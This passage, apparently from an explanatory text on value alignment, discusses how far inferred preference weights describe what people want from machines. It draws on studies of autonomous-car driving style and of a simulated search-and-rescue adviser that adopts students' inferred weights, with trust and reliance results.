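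This is promising evidence that response times help, but for a group rather than one new individual. The theory also averages over several people who share the same weights. The features in the experiment were each participant's own ratings of the foods, so the input already contained much of what distinguished one person from another. Outside a laboratory, response times also include time spent reading long answers and being interrupted. A cautious person takes longer over every choice, so all their weights look smaller, although the ratios between them stay the same.

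### Whether people want their own weights used

Even accurate weights may not describe how a person wants a machine to behave. In 2017, Basu and colleagues tested this in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?*. Participants tended to prefer a car that drove significantly more defensively than they did, and they believed that this style was their own. Their preferences also depended on the driving situation.

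A car that copied the weights inferred from such a person's driving would therefore be too aggressive for them. Hierarchical estimation would not correct this. If most people drive more aggressively than they want to be driven, the population mean has the same bias, and shrinkage pulls the newcomer's estimated weights towards it. To correct it, the investigator would have to collect people's judgements as passengers as well as data on how they drive.

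In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a machine adopts a person's inferred weights. Fifty-four students searched a simulated town for gunmen. At each of 40 sites in a mission, an automated adviser recommended entering at once or waiting about 15 seconds for an armoured robot. Meeting a gunman without the robot reduced the player's health. The adviser used Bayesian IRL to infer how much weight each student gave to health relative to time.

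Every student completed three missions. In one, the adviser assumed that the student shared its own fixed weights. In another, it inferred the student's weights and used them to predict behaviour, but still based its recommendations on its fixed weights. In the third, it adopted the inferred weights as its own.

For 30 of the students, the adviser began with a prior based on earlier participants. Average trust was nearly the same in the three missions, at 0.73, 0.71 and 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. Students were less willing to rely on the adviser that adopted their weights (3.70 out of 7) than on the one that learned nothing (4.34). Bhat and colleagues suggest that small adjustments may have made the adviser that adopted their weights seem unpredictable.

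The other 24 students had an adviser that started by treating all weights as equally likely. Trust reached 0.65 when the adviser adopted the student's weights, compared with 0.42 and 0.45 when it kept its own. Students also reported less frustration, though the team's measured performance did not differ significantly. Personal weights therefore helped when the adviser started with a poor guess, but not when it started with a good description of the group. The students were similar to one another and mostly cared more about health than time, so a more varied population might benefit more from personal weights.

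Trust also affects how much the adviser can learn. In the model that Bhat and colleagues used, a person follows a recommendation with a probability equal to their trust, and otherwise makes a Boltzmann-rational choice. If trust is 0.8, someone who would choose the recommended action 90 per cent of the time without advice follows the recommendation 98 per cent of the time, and someone who would choose it only 10 per cent of the time still follows the recommendation 82 per cent of the time. The adviser therefore learns little from agreement. Refusals are more informative, because the second person is nine times as likely to refuse, but with the informed prior, students refused only about four recommendations in 40.
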